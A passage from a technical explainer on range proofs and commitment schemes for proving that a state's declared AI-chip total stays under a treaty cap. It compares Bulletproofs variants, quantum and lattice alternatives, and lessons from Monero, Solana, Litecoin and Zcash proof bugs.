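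## Other range proofs and the effect of quantum computers

Several other range proofs can show that the headroom is not negative. Some are shorter or faster than a Bulletproof, and a few rest on different assumptions. For a cap declaration, the size of the proof matters less than how long a rival can rely on the result. Anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could forge most of these proofs, and that became a nearer prospect in 2026.

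### Shorter Bulletproofs

Part of a Bulletproof's length comes from hiding the bit vectors behind masks before the halving starts. Bulletproofs+ avoids that step by using a *weighted inner product*, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors, weights the products by y, y², y³ and so on, and adds them. For (4, 1) and (6, 10) with y = 3, the result is 24 × 3 + 10 × 9 = 162, or 8 modulo 11. *Bulletproofs+*, by Chung and colleagues, makes the halving argument itself zero-knowledge, so the vectors need no separate masks. According to *Comparing Bulletproofs+ and Bulletproofs* (suyash67, 2020), the main difference is in the last round, where the prover uses a short protocol like Schnorr's instead of sending the last two numbers openly.

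This saves three values, or 96 bytes. The cryptocurrency project Monero (2020) found that the saving is the same no matter how many payments a proof covers. The proof for the five-facility declaration would shrink from 800 to 704 bytes.

Bulletproofs++ uses bigger digits. In base 16, the headroom of 185,000 has the digits 2, 13, 2, 10 and 8. Base 16 was wasteful in Maxwell's ring signatures, because each digit needed a branch for every value it could take. *Bulletproofs++* replaces the branches with a *reciprocal argument*. The prover commits to the digits and to the number of times each of the sixteen values occurs. The verifier then picks a random α, and the prover shows that

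1/(α + 2) + 1/(α + 13) + 1/(α + 2) + 1/(α + 10) + 1/(α + 8) = 2/(α + 2) + 1/(α + 8) + 1/(α + 10) + 1/(α + 13)

The left side has one fraction per digit, and the right side has one per permitted value, multiplied by that value's count. If a cheat used −3 as a digit, the left side would contain 1/(α − 3), and a combination of the sixteen permitted fractions could match it only at a few unlucky values of α. The proof relies on the same assumptions as a Bulletproof.

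### Sums of squares

Every integer from 0 upwards is a sum of four squares, and no negative integer is. For example, 185,000 is 430² + 10² + 0² + 0². A declarant can therefore commit to four numbers and prove that their squares add up to the headroom. If the declarant first multiplies the headroom by 4 and adds 1, three squares are enough. In this example, 740,001 is 860² + 20² + 1².

With Pedersen commitments, showing that the headroom is a sum of squares doesn't by itself prove that it is nonnegative, because the arithmetic wraps around. In the toy group, a headroom of −1 is equivalent to 10, which is 3² + 1².

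An older remedy is the *integer commitment*, which *Integer Commitments, Old and New Tools* (Haitner, Lindell and Makriyannis, 2025) explains in detail. It looks like a Pedersen commitment but works modulo the product of two secret primes. Its numbers eventually wrap around, but nobody can find out where without knowing the primes. A declarant that knew them could open a commitment to different numbers, so the states would need a trusted party to generate the product or a computationally heavy protocol to check it. The most efficient range proofs for these commitments also let a cheating declarant pass with a number somewhat outside the range, and a negative number would allow extra chips under the cap.

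*Efficient Range Proofs with Transparent Setup from Bounded Integer Commitments*, by Couteau, Klooß and colleagues, returns to Pedersen commitments in a somewhat larger group. The prover also shows that the hidden numbers are too small for the squares to wrap around. However, a fast proof of smallness guarantees only that each hidden number equals a fraction with a small numerator and denominator. In the toy group, 4 would pass as 1/3, since 3 × 4 is 12, or 1 modulo 11. The paper therefore defines the committed number as the fraction rounded to the nearest integer, and proves that the argument from squares still works.

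Couteau and colleagues' proofs are fast, but the cap protocol adds commitments from many sites, and a cheater could commit to fractions with different denominators. Their analysis covers adding a known integer to a commitment and multiplying a commitment by a known integer. Adding many such commitments together would need its own security analysis.

### Proofs for any statement

A general-purpose proof system can prove that any program ran correctly on hidden inputs. The declarant would write the whole claim, including every range and the total, as one program. Groth16, a widely used system from 2016, produces proofs of three group elements, or 192 bytes on a common curve, however many facilities there are. It needs a trusted setup. Systems built on hash functions avoid the setup, but their proofs are much larger. In either case, experts have to check both the proof system and whether the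 program states the claim correctly.

For a single 64-bit number, the options compare as follows:

| Proof | Size | Proving and verifying | Trusted setup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit by bit | 10,304 bytes | 1,450 ms and 1,500 ms in Python | No |
| Bulletproof | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms and 1.8 ms in Rust | No |
| Bulletproofs+ | 576 bytes | Similar to a Bulletproof | No |
| Bulletproofs++ | 416 bytes | About 5 and 3 times faster than a Bulletproof | No |
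| Squares, bounded integers | 545 bytes | About 40 and 13 times fewer group multiplications than a Bulletproof | No |
| Squares, secret primes | Larger than a Bulletproof | Slower than a Bulletproof | Usually |
| Groth16 | 192 bytes | Depends on the program; verifying takes milliseconds | Yes |

The millisecond timings are Gopalakrishna's. The other comparisons come from different papers and machines, so small differences between rows mean little.

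### What matters for a cap declaration

If a state filed four declarations a year, switching to Bulletproofs+ would save it 384 bytes annually, too little to affect the choice of proof. It matters more that rival states can agree on the assumptions and that each has experts who can read the verifier and find its mistakes. The bit-by-bit proof is the easiest to audit. The original Bulletproof is harder, but researchers have had since 2017 to attack it, and they have found and fixed real flaws in its software. A trusted setup would be the hardest feature to accept, because each state would have to believe that nobody on the other side had kept the secret numbers used in the setup.

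Speed could matter if an agreement required a commitment for every server. A million chips at eight per server would mean 125,000 commitments. Scaled up, the laptop timings in the original Bulletproofs paper suggest that a joint proof with 32 bits per server would take about 27 minutes to make and two minutes to verify. Bulletproofs++ might cut the proving time to about three minutes, since its speed advantage grows to 9.5 times when it combines 32 proofs. The extra speed would help if states filed daily or if inspectors had to verify proofs on a small, isolated device, but 27 minutes is fine for quarterly filings.

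### If a declarant can compute discrete logarithms

Shor's algorithm lets a large quantum computer compute discrete logarithms quickly. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker needs only one such computation to break some systems. The computation reveals a secret relation between the system's fixed public parameters, which the attacker can then use repeatedly on an ordinary computer. The paper lists Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs among the vulnerable systems.

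In the chip protocol, that relation is h, the logarithm of H, and a declarant that knows h can make a valid range proof no matter how far its total exceeds the cap. The forged proof looks exactly like an honest one. Babbush and colleagues note that thieves could drain a private pool of cryptocurrency unnoticed until its balance reached zero. A false chip declaration has no balance to run out, so only evidence about the chips themselves could expose it.

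A rival with the same quantum computer still learns nothing about the counts, because Pedersen commitments hide perfectly. The Bulletproof preserves this secrecy because, for any published proof, the same number of choices of masks and blinding factors would have produced that proof from each permitted headroom. The proof therefore gives no evidence for one permitted headroom over another. The hashes don't help the rival either, because they depend only on published values. This holds whether or not the hash function behaves like a random one.

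In practice, secrecy depends on details outside the equations. The random numbers have to come from a good source. If the declarant hides an opening inside a range proof for an inspector, the two must not use an elliptic-curve key exchange to agree on their shared secret, because a quantum computer could recover that secret from a recording of the exchange. Secrecy also depends on the choice of proof. Couteau and colleagues get their short proofs by using short blinding factors in a large group. Someone who could compute discrete logarithms could test each possible count to see which one gave a short blinding factor, and so read old declarations.

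The date of a declaration therefore decides what it is worth:

| Situation | Are the counts still secret? | Does the proof still show the total was under the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Rival verified it before the declarant could compute h | Yes | Yes |
| Someone first sees it afterwards, with no reliable date | Yes | No |
| Declarant files it afterwards | Yes | No |

The first row has an important exception. An inspector may ask years later for the opening of an old commitment, to compare it with shipping records. A declarant that has since learned h can then open it to whatever number the records show. The old proof still shows that the committed total was under the cap, but the commitment no longer fixes the count at any one site.

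The rival also can't be sure when the danger begins, because a state might keep its quantum computer secret, so an agreement needs to retire these commitments well before anyone announces one.

### How large a quantum computer it would take

The published estimates have fallen quickly. They count *logical qubits*, which are error-corrected units made from many physical qubits, and *Toffoli gates*, the operations that account for most of the running time. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reports that the estimate for breaking Bitcoin's curve fell from about 2,330 logical qubits and 230 billion Toffoli gates in 2017 to 1,200–1,450 logical qubits and 70–90 million gates in 2026.

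The lower figures come from Babbush and colleagues, who estimate that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could do the computation in 18 to 23 minutes. They withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers but published a zero-knowledge proof that they have a circuit of the stated size for the main step.

Other designs need fewer physical qubits but assume different hardware. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that the computation would need no more than 30,000 cat qubits running for one hour. Cat qubits have built-in protection against some errors. IonQ, which sells quantum computers, estimates 20,000 qubits running for just under 26 days.

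In November 2026, Guang, Xiong and colleagues split the computation of a discrete logarithm into 102 shorter runs of Shor's algorithm (*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*). Each run needs 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, compared with 1,457 and 39.3 million for the original single run. The shorter runs take about 26 times as much work in total. A declarant could wait that long because it needs only one logarithm for the whole treaty, whereas a thief trying to intercept a payment could not.

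No such machine was publicly known when *Quantum Horizon* appeared in June. The largest devices it lists had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and experiments had produced at most about a hundred logical qubits.

States could make slow quantum computers less useful by generating H and the other public elements for each filing from a hash of a fresh nonce supplied by the rival. If the declarant had one day to respond, a 26-day computation would finish too late, but a 20-minute computation would still be fast enough. A larger curve wouldn't help for long either. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking a 1,024-bit curve would require almost 5,000 logical qubits, and they expect this to happen soon after 256-bit curves are broken.

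### New doubts about ordinary computers

Attacks with ordinary computers may be the more immediate threat. But in October 2026, *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) still described square-root methods, which take about 2^128 steps on a 256-bit curve, as the best general attacks on elliptic curves with such computers.

In the Slovak news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo reported that researchers in Bochum had posted a faster, subexponential algorithm for ordinary computers in late October. Kanno (菅野) discusses another subexponential algorithm, posted on November 24, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Has ECDSA, Bitcoin's type of signature, really been broken?"). "Subexponential" describes how the running time grows with the size of the numbers. Such an algorithm can still be slower than the old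 methods at 256 bits, so being subexponential doesn't by itself show that today's curves are unsafe.

At the start of December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged organisations to switch as soon as possible but did not describe the attack. According to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a joint statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

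Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, identifies the affected systems as elliptic curves. The NSA still allows the 384-bit curve P-384 as a stopgap, so Wang infers that the attack works on 256-bit curves but won't scale to larger ones. Wang's theory that the NSA had known about the attack for a decade is speculation. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, gave a broader warning that also covered RSA.

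It is unclear whether either of the published algorithms prompted the advisory. Even so, a new agreement should not rely on a 256-bit curve. On P-384, a 64-bit Bulletproof would take 1,024 bytes and the whole five-facility declaration about 1.5 kilobytes, so the larger curve would add very little data. Moving to P-384 would be only a temporary measure. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and that the ability to change algorithms quickly matters more than confidence in any one of them. The parties to a chip agreement should therefore settle in advance how they will replace the group and the proof.

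An attack by an ordinary computer would have the same consequences for declarations as a quantum one.

### Keeping old openings binding

Grin's switch commitments can protect the openings of old commitments. Facility 1, for example, has three chips. The declarant picks a preliminary blinding factor of 2 and computes the ElGamal pair (2G, 3G + 2H), which is (4, 3) in the toy group. If the hash of this pair is 2, the declarant adds it to the preliminary factor to get the real blinding factor, 4. The published commitment is then 8 × 12 = 96, which reduces to 4 in the toy group, as before.

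At first, an inspector accepts the ordinary opening (3, 4). Once binding looks doubtful, the inspector also asks for the preliminary factor, recomputes the pair and its hash, and checks that they produce the real factor. A declarant that knows h can find other ordinary openings but can't find one that also fits the hash.

The loss of perfect hiding matters less for chip inspections than for payments, because the inspector is supposed to learn the count being opened. The declarant would reveal nothing about the other sites. But the declarant has to build its commitments this way from the beginning, and the method doesn't repair the range proof, which a declarant that already knew h when it filed could still forge.

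### Lattice commitments

New declarations need a different foundation. Lattice commitments use lists of small random numbers and public tables of large ones. A toy version works modulo 97, with (31, 58) and (12, 77) as the public lists. To commit to a count x, the declarant picks a short list r and publishes two inner products, adding x to the second:

| Site | Count x | Random list r | First value | Second value |
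|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (1, −1) | 70 | 35 |
| 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | 58 | 79 |
| Sum | 5 | (1, 0) | 31 | 17 |

Adding the published values modulo 97 gives a commitment to five chips, just as with Pedersen. Binding relies on a second short list being hard to find, which researchers believe is true even for quantum computers. The random lists grow as commitments are added, so the states have to choose parameters that allow for the largest number of facilities.

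The proofs are much larger than Bulletproofs. Couteau and colleagues fit 180 range proofs for 32-bit numbers into 1.21 megabytes, or about 6.7 kilobytes each. *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (Yeoh, Boddu and colleagues, 2026) describes a lattice-based ledger built at JPMorganChase. For a transaction with 1,024 types of asset, the average per asset is 1.87 kilobytes, 4.27 milliseconds to prove and 0.37 milliseconds to verify, so the full transaction is about 1.9 megabytes and takes over four seconds to prove. The transaction contains more than range proofs, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the table above. A treaty could easily accommodate files of this size.

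The greater drawback is weaker secrecy. The commitments of Yeoh and colleagues also work as encryptions, so they hide the committed values only as long as a lattice problem stays hard. A rival could store a declaration and read it if someone solved that problem decades later.

Lattice assumptions are also newer than those behind elliptic curves. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. Wang mentions a later quantum attack on the family of lattices that Yeoh and colleagues use, but it is far too slow to be practical.

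States that don't want to rely on one assumption could require two declarations, one with Pedersen commitments on a large curve and one with lattice commitments. Inspectors would check openings against both. A declarant over the cap would then have to break both systems to pass. Because the Pedersen version hides the counts perfectly, adding it to the lattice version would not make the counts easier to discover.

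## What confidential cryptocurrencies have shown

Confidential cryptocurrencies have used Pedersen commitments and range proofs to protect money for years, and thieves have had a strong incentive to look for mistakes. That record is the best evidence of how the cap protocol's parts work in practice.

The idea reached Bitcoin developers during a discussion of audits. In September 2013, the developer Mark Friedenbach wrote that it would be useful to audit customers' accounts without revealing private data. Back (2013), in *homomorphic coin value (validatable but encrypted)*, replied with a scheme for encrypted amounts that the network could still check, and suggested it for information that is commercially sensitive but has to be auditable, a description that fits chip counts well. The same day, Back found a mistake that meant the scheme was much less efficient than it had seemed. Within a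 week, though, Back predicted that each coin would take about 2.5 kilobytes.

Maxwell credits Back's proposal as the origin of Confidential Transactions. These became the default for ordinary payments in Elements, a blockchain platform based on Bitcoin. Maxwell's ring-signature range proofs were almost the size Back had predicted.

### The balance equation

A hidden payment spends old coins, called inputs, and creates new ones, called outputs. One output usually returns change to the sender. Every amount is inside a Pedersen commitment except the fee f, which is public. The network accepts the payment only if

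(In₁ + In₂ + ...) − (Out₁ + Out₂ + ...) − fG = 0

The sender chooses the blinding factors so that they cancel as well. Maxwell's version of the equation also allows inputs with public amounts, and the cap enters the chip protocol in the same way:

| Hidden payment | Chip cap |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The cap K, which is public |
| Outputs to payees | The facilities' commitments |
| Hidden amounts | Chip counts |
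| Public fee | Chips that the declarant has already disclosed, if any |
| Change that the sender keeps | Headroom |

In the toy group, a public input of 8 becomes 8G, which equals 3. The three facilities' commitments are 4, 8 and 3, and the headroom commitment is 18. The product of all four is 1,728, which is also 3 modulo 23, so the "payment" balances with no fee.

The sender of a payment makes the commitment to the change, so a dishonest sender can fail the equation check. In the chip protocol, the rival computes the headroom commitment by subtraction, so the equation always holds, and only the range proofs can catch a declarant whose committed total is over the cap.

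Back noticed that only splitting coins requires range proofs. Someone who merges several coins into one doesn't need a new proof, because the sum of nonnegative amounts can't be negative. A declarant that moved all the chips from two sites into one could similarly add the old commitments without a new range proof, although the saved computation would hardly matter for a quarterly filing.

In Mimblewimble, a design that several cryptocurrencies use, the blinding factors don't cancel, so the left side of the equation equals a multiple of H instead of zero. The sender and the payee jointly sign with the multiplier as the secret key, which they can do only if the amounts balance. The proof that sealed counts add up to a known total works in much the same way.

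According to Ruggero (2026), Grin launched its Mimblewimble network in January 2019 and Tari followed in summer 2025. Litecoin has offered Mimblewimble as an optional extension since May 2022.

### Accounts with a hidden balance

Other systems give each user an account with an encrypted balance instead of a collection of separate coins. Zether, a design for the Ethereum blockchain, does this, and Solana, another public blockchain, stores confidential balances in a similar form. To send a hidden amount, the user subtracts it from the balance and proves with a Bulletproof that the remainder is not negative.

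This is the closest match to the cap. The declarant could open an account with a public balance of 1,000,000 and "pay" each facility its chip count. The first payment of 120,000 would leave 880,000, and all five payments would leave 185,000, the headroom. The network computes the encrypted remainder itself, just as a rival computes D. As long as no payment is negative, the balance never rises, so the declarant needs to prove only that the final balance is not negative.

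Solana's software offers an even closer parallel. To show that a hidden number v is below a maximum that isn't a power of two, it proves that both v and (maximum − 1) − v are in range, as zkSecurity explains in an audit of the code. If v is the chip total and the maximum is K + 1, the second number is K − v, the headroom under the cap.

Solana encrypts balances with *twisted ElGamal*, which attaches a second element to a Pedersen commitment so that a key holder can read the committed amount. In the toy group, suppose an inspector's secret key is 2. The inverse of 2 modulo 11 is 6, so the public key P is 6H, or 16. Facility 1's commitment is 4, with blinding factor 4, and the declarant attaches 4P, which is 16^4, or 9. Because the secret key is 2, the inspector combines two copies of this element, 9 × 9 = 81, which reduces to 12, or 4H. Dividing the commitment, 4, by 12 gives 8, which is 3G,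 so Facility 1 has three chips.

The issuer of a Solana token can name an auditor whose key can decrypt every transfer amount. A chip agreement could give an inspectorate the same access, so the declarant would not have to send a separate opening for each site. But anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could read stored declarations, as with ordinary ElGamal commitments.

### What Monero saved

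The cryptocurrency Monero hides every amount by default. In December 2017, the project forecast that Bulletproofs would shrink a typical payment with two outputs from 13.2 to about 2.5 kilobytes (Monero, 2017). The network adopted them on October 18, 2018 (Spagni, 2018, *Monero 0.13.0 "Beryllium Bullet" Release*), and moved to Bulletproofs+ in August 2022.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
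| Bulletproofs, 2018 | Average transaction | 18.5 KB | 3 KB |
| Bulletproofs, 2018 | Average fee | 60 cents | 2 cents |
| Bulletproofs+, 2022 | One input, two outputs | 1.42 KB | 1.33 KB |
| Bulletproofs+, 2022 | Two inputs, two outputs | 1.92 KB | 1.83 KB |

Bitcoin Magazine's *Monero Transaction Fees Reduced by 97% After Bulletproofs Upgrade* reports the 2018 figures from the analytics firm Coin Metrics. The average transaction shrank by about 84%, which is consistent with Monero's own figure of at least 80%. The fee fell by about 97%, so something besides transaction size must have contributed, such as a change in the coin's price or the fee per kilobyte.

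The second upgrade did far less. The table's figures for it are Monero's calculations from before the change. sethforprivacy (2022), in *Monero will undergo a network upgrade on 16th July, 2022*, expected transactions to become 5–7% smaller and verification 5–7% faster. The upgrade was later moved to August 13. The range proof was already only part of a fairly small transaction, so cutting 96 bytes from it couldn't save much.

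On Solana, range proofs take much more computation to verify than the other proofs in a hidden payment. At the time of the audit, Solana assigned 368,000 units of computation to verifying a joint range proof covering 256 bits, the number of bits in the five-facility declaration. It assigned between 2,600 and 16,400 units to each of the other types of proof in the system.

Monero also had outside specialists, including the firms Quarkslab and Kudelski Security, examine its Bulletproofs code, and the developers made several corrections before the upgrade. A chip agreement could easily copy this precaution, though Solana's history shows that an audit isn't enough.

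### When a false proof passes

When a cryptocurrency hides amounts, the network has to rely on proofs because nobody can add up the coins as they could on a public ledger. If the verifier accepts a false range proof, someone can create money and every commitment will still balance. *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (Trail of Bits, 2023) links the missing value in the original Bulletproofs instructions to this risk. In a chip agreement, the same flaw would let a declarant exceed the cap while its declaration passed every check.

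On April 16, 2025, a researcher called LonelySloth reported that Solana's proof-checking program, which had already been audited, left some elements out of its Fiat–Shamir hash. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, an attacker could have used this flaw to forge proofs and mint unlimited tokens. Engineers then found a similar error elsewhere in the code. They had patched most of the network within two days, and nobody found evidence of an attack.

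In June, a zkSecurity researcher found another omission, this time in an OR-proof about fees. The proof shows that a hidden fee is either the correct percentage of the payment or the maximum fee, without revealing which. As in an OR-proof for a bit, the prover supplies part of the challenge. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains how leaving that part out of a hash allowed a prover to forge proofs.

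To save time, the verifier combined several equations into one by giving them random weights. Suppose an honest proof makes two quantities zero modulo 11, and the verifier checks only that the first plus w times the second is zero. If the second is 5, a cheat who can still adjust the first after learning that w is 3 sets it to 7. The sum is 7 + 15 = 22, which is 0 modulo 11, so the check passes although neither quantity is zero. A cheat had this freedom because the hash that produced w didn't cover the prover's part of the challenge.

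Adding one line of code fixed the error. But this was the second such flaw in two months, so engineers switched off confidential transfers on June 11 and the whole proof-checking program on June 19. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) reports no known exploit and says that almost no real money was moving through the system. Because there was little to steal, the absence of theft is weak evidence that the flaw was hard to find.

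zkSecurity's later audit lasted four weeks and found no serious vulnerabilities. However, the auditors questioned whether Solana should combine checks at all, because its way of choosing the weights had already caused two bugs and the gain in speed was debatable. Solana Compass' *Confidential Transfers return to Solana mainnet after year long security pause* gives June 17, 2026 as the date the feature came back.

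The verifier for a chip cap doesn't need to save milliseconds, so it should check every equation separately. The states also need a plan for the months when they may have to stop trusting the software. Solana's users could fall back on sending tokens without hiding the amounts, but a treaty would need another way to check totals, such as letting an inspectorate see the openings.

### Finding out afterwards

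According to Litecoin's postmortem, an attacker exploited a flaw in its Mimblewimble extension in March 2026. The attacker spent a hidden coin worth at most 1.21 litecoin but supplied a different commitment in its place, then moved 85,034 litecoin to the public part of the ledger. The software compared commitments with the recorded ones when it handled new transactions, but it didn't repeat the full check when it accepted a finished block, so an attacker able to mine a block could get around it.

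The equation balanced here but contained the wrong commitment, and the range proof was not at fault. A chip declarant could try the same thing by showing inspectors one commitment for a site and using another in the sum. The rival should therefore take every commitment from the filed declaration, and inspectors should check openings against that declaration too.

Litecoin's developers found the bug during an internal review. A scan of the ledger revealed the theft, because the false commitment and the huge withdrawal were both on the public record. The attacker agreed to return the money for a bounty of 850 litecoin.

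Zcash, which hides more than Litecoin does, fared worse. Its Orchard pool uses general-purpose proofs instead of Bulletproofs to hide both the amount and which coin a user is spending. On May 29, 2026, Taylor Hornby used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model to find a missing constraint that let a false multiplication pass verification, and in a private test used the flaw to counterfeit coins without limit. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby explain in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that the flaw had existed since May 2022 and that cryptography alone can't show whether anyone exploited it.

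Wilcox and colleagues think earlier exploitation is unlikely, because experts had missed the flaw for four years and developers fixed it within days. Their argument is reasonable, but it rests on who was likely to have found the flaw, and no one can confirm it from the ledger. A rival state that learned of a four-year-old flaw in a chip treaty would also be unable to check whether the other side had exploited it, and would probably be less willing to assume that it hadn't.

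Zcash's developers responded with a new pool, Ironwood, which The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* describes as an effort to make the supply verifiable again. The plan uses a *turnstile*, which publicly counts the coins leaving the old pool and never lets out more than went in. This limits the damage from counterfeits but doesn't identify them, so if counterfeits leave first, honest owners may be unable to move their own coins out.

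A chip agreement would have a better remedy for some flaws than a cryptocurrency has. With an error like the one Solana fixed in June, the rival could check the equations in old declarations one by one, and forged proofs would fail. If a gap in the hash made the old challenges unreliable, the rival could ask the declarant to prove the same commitments again with corrected software. An honest declarant that had kept its counts and blinding factors could do this, but one that had used the flaw to hide an excess couldn't, unless it had also broken the binding of the commitments. The agreement should therefore require declarants to keep their counts and blinding factors. A recheck like this would be much harder for a cryptocurrency, because it would need the cooperation of everyone who had ever held a coin.

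### Where chips differ from coins

A hidden coin exists only on its ledger and has no value outside it, so the money supply is fully verified if the commitments balance, the range proofs are sound and the software has no bugs. These checks aren't enough for chips, because a chip left out of a declaration still works, and hiding it makes room under the cap for another.

Each input to a payment is also the output of an earlier payment that the network checked, and this history goes back to when the coins were issued. A declared chip count has no comparable history. If the declarant enters 310,000 for a facility that holds 610,000 chips, the cryptography cannot detect the discrepancy.

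The recipient of a hidden payment also learns the amount and wants to be paid in full, so a shop expecting 50 coins would notice a commitment to 30. zkSecurity argues that exploitation of the June flaw would have been detectable because the receiver and the fee authority can both decrypt what they receive. A chip facility, by contrast, belongs to the declarant or answers to it, and gains nothing by complaining that its count is too low. An inspector with the right to demand openings could check the counts instead, but only at sites the inspector knows about.

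## Proving the total when no one knows every count

Suppose the five facilities belong to five rival companies in the same country, and none of them will show its count to the others or to the government. The country still has to prove that the total is at most a million chips.

Most of the declaration needs no cooperation. Each company can publish a commitment to its own count and prove that the count is in range, and anyone can then compute the headroom commitment D. But whoever makes the range proof on D has to know the headroom, K − S, and the blinding factor, −R, and both depend on secrets from all five companies.

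### Masks that cancel

The simplest solution lets a coordinator learn the total but no single count. Every pair of companies privately agrees on two random numbers, or *masks*, one for the counts and one for the blinding factors. One company in the pair adds the masks to its count and blinding factor, and the other subtracts them. The companies then send their masked numbers to the coordinator. When it adds up the counts and the blinding factors separately, the masks cancel and leave S and R.

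Say the three toy facilities belong to companies 1, 2 and 3. Companies 1 and 2 agree on the masks 7 and 3, companies 1 and 3 on 5 and 10, and companies 2 and 3 on 8 and 4. The company with the lower number adds. Modulo 11, they send:

| Company | Masked count | Sent | Masked blinding factor | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 7 + 5 | 4 | 4 + 3 + 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 − 7 + 8 | 3 | 7 − 3 + 4 | 8 |
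| 3 | 1 − 5 − 8 | 10 | 5 − 10 − 4 | 2 |
| Sum | | 17, or 6 | | 16, or 5 |

The coordinator now knows that S is 6 and R is 5. From these and the cap of 8, it can compute the opening of D, which is (2, 6), and then prove that the headroom is in range just as a single declarant would.

In practice, the companies draw each mask uniformly from 0 to q − 1 and use it only once. Five companies need masks for ten pairs. *zk-DEAP* (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026) describes a 2017 protocol called SecAgg that uses pairwise masks to train a shared AI model on data that stays with its owners. The paper estimates that SecAgg needs about 8 kilobytes per participant for a group of 100. SecAgg doesn't check what the participants send.

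In the chip version, the coordinator uses the public commitments to check that S and R open the combined commitment, 4, as they do here. If company 3 had sent 9 instead of 10, the total would have been 5, and SG + RH would have been 9 × 13 = 117, or 2, instead of 4. Because the commitments are binding, no company can make a wrong total pass this check.

A failed check doesn't show which company sent the wrong numbers. To make that company identifiable, each pair of companies can sign and publish a commitment to its masks. The commitment is 7G + 3H = 6 for companies 1 and 2, and 5G + 10H = 3 for companies 1 and 3. Company 1 sent (4, 6), and 4G + 6H = 3. Combining its count commitment with the two mask commitments gives 4 × 6 × 3 = 72, which also reduces to 3, so company 1 sent the right numbers.

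### What the coordinator and colluding companies learn

The coordinator could leak the total, S, but it can't forge the proof, because the rival state computes D for itself. The companies therefore only have to trust the coordinator to keep S secret. But if only one company opened a new site between two filings, anyone who knows S for both filings can get a good estimate of that site's size from the change.

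Four companies that collude with the coordinator can work out the fifth company's count. In the original example, the first four hold 505,000 chips, and subtracting that from the total of 815,000 leaves 310,000. Any protocol that reveals the total to the colluders has this weakness. A smaller group colluding with the coordinator learns only the combined count of the other companies.

Without the coordinator's help, the four companies learn from a valid proof only that the fifth holds at most 495,000 chips. However, they know every mask that the fifth company used, so they could work out its count if they intercepted its message to the coordinator. The companies should therefore encrypt their messages to the coordinator.

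The four could also probe the fifth company's count by overstating their own. If they committed to a combined 700,000 chips and the headroom proof failed, they would know that the fifth held more than 300,000. Allowing only one filing per period, with no second attempts under different commitments, limits them to one such test per period.

### Withholding the blinding factors

A coordinator that knows both S and R can prove other things about the total to anyone, for instance that it exceeds 800,000. The companies can prevent this by giving the coordinator only the masked counts. Tari Labs, a cryptocurrency developer, describes how Grin extended Bulletproofs so that several parties can jointly prove that a value they know is within a range, while each keeps its part of the blinding factor secret.

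This works because D's blinding factor, γ, enters a Bulletproof only through the answer τ = z²γ + uτ₁ + u²τ₂, which the companies can compute in pieces. In the toy Bulletproof from earlier, z was 2, u was 6 and τ was 10. The companies' parts of γ are −4, −7 and −5, or 7, 4 and 6 modulo 11, and each company picks its own parts of τ₁ and τ₂:

| Company | Part of γ | Part of τ₁ | Part of τ₂ | Part of τ |
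|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 85, or 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 70, or 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 42, or 9 |
| Sum | 17, or 6 | 14, or 3 | 15, or 4 | 21, or 10 |

The finished proof looks like any other Bulletproof. Each company should compute the challenges itself, as in Grin's version. If a coordinator supplied them, it could send a company several challenges for the same random numbers and use the answers to solve for that company's blinding factor. Tari Labs is unsure what else a dishonest coordinator could do.

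Without R, the coordinator can't check the total against the commitments, so a wrong count comes to light only when the finished proof fails.

### When nobody may know the total

The companies may not want anyone to learn S. *Distributed Security* (2026) uses the term *collaborative zero-knowledge* for a technique that lets several parties prove a statement about their combined data without any of them knowing all of it.

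The companies already hold the headroom in pieces, or *shares*. In the toy example, company 1's share is 8 − 3 = 5, and the others have −2 and −1. But the range proof needs the bits of the headroom, and adding up the companies' bits doesn't produce them unless someone also does the carrying. For example, 3 and 1 are 11 and 01 in binary. Adding them digit by digit without carrying gives 12, but their sum is 100.

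*Multi-party computation* lets the companies do the carrying on numbers that none of them can see. Each bit exists only as random-looking shares, one per company. For the headroom of 2, which is 10 in binary, the shares might be:

| Company | Share of b₀ | Share of b₁ | Share of b₀ + 2b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 15, or 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 13, or 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 18, or 7 |
| Sum | 22, or 0 | 12, or 1 | 13, or 2 |

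Each company can add its own shares without talking to the others. Multiplying two hidden numbers p and q takes communication, because the product includes terms such as company 1's share of p times company 2's share of q. The usual method starts with shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. The companies reveal p − a and q − b, which look random, and use the identity

pq = c + (p − a)b + (q − b)a + (p − a)(q − b)

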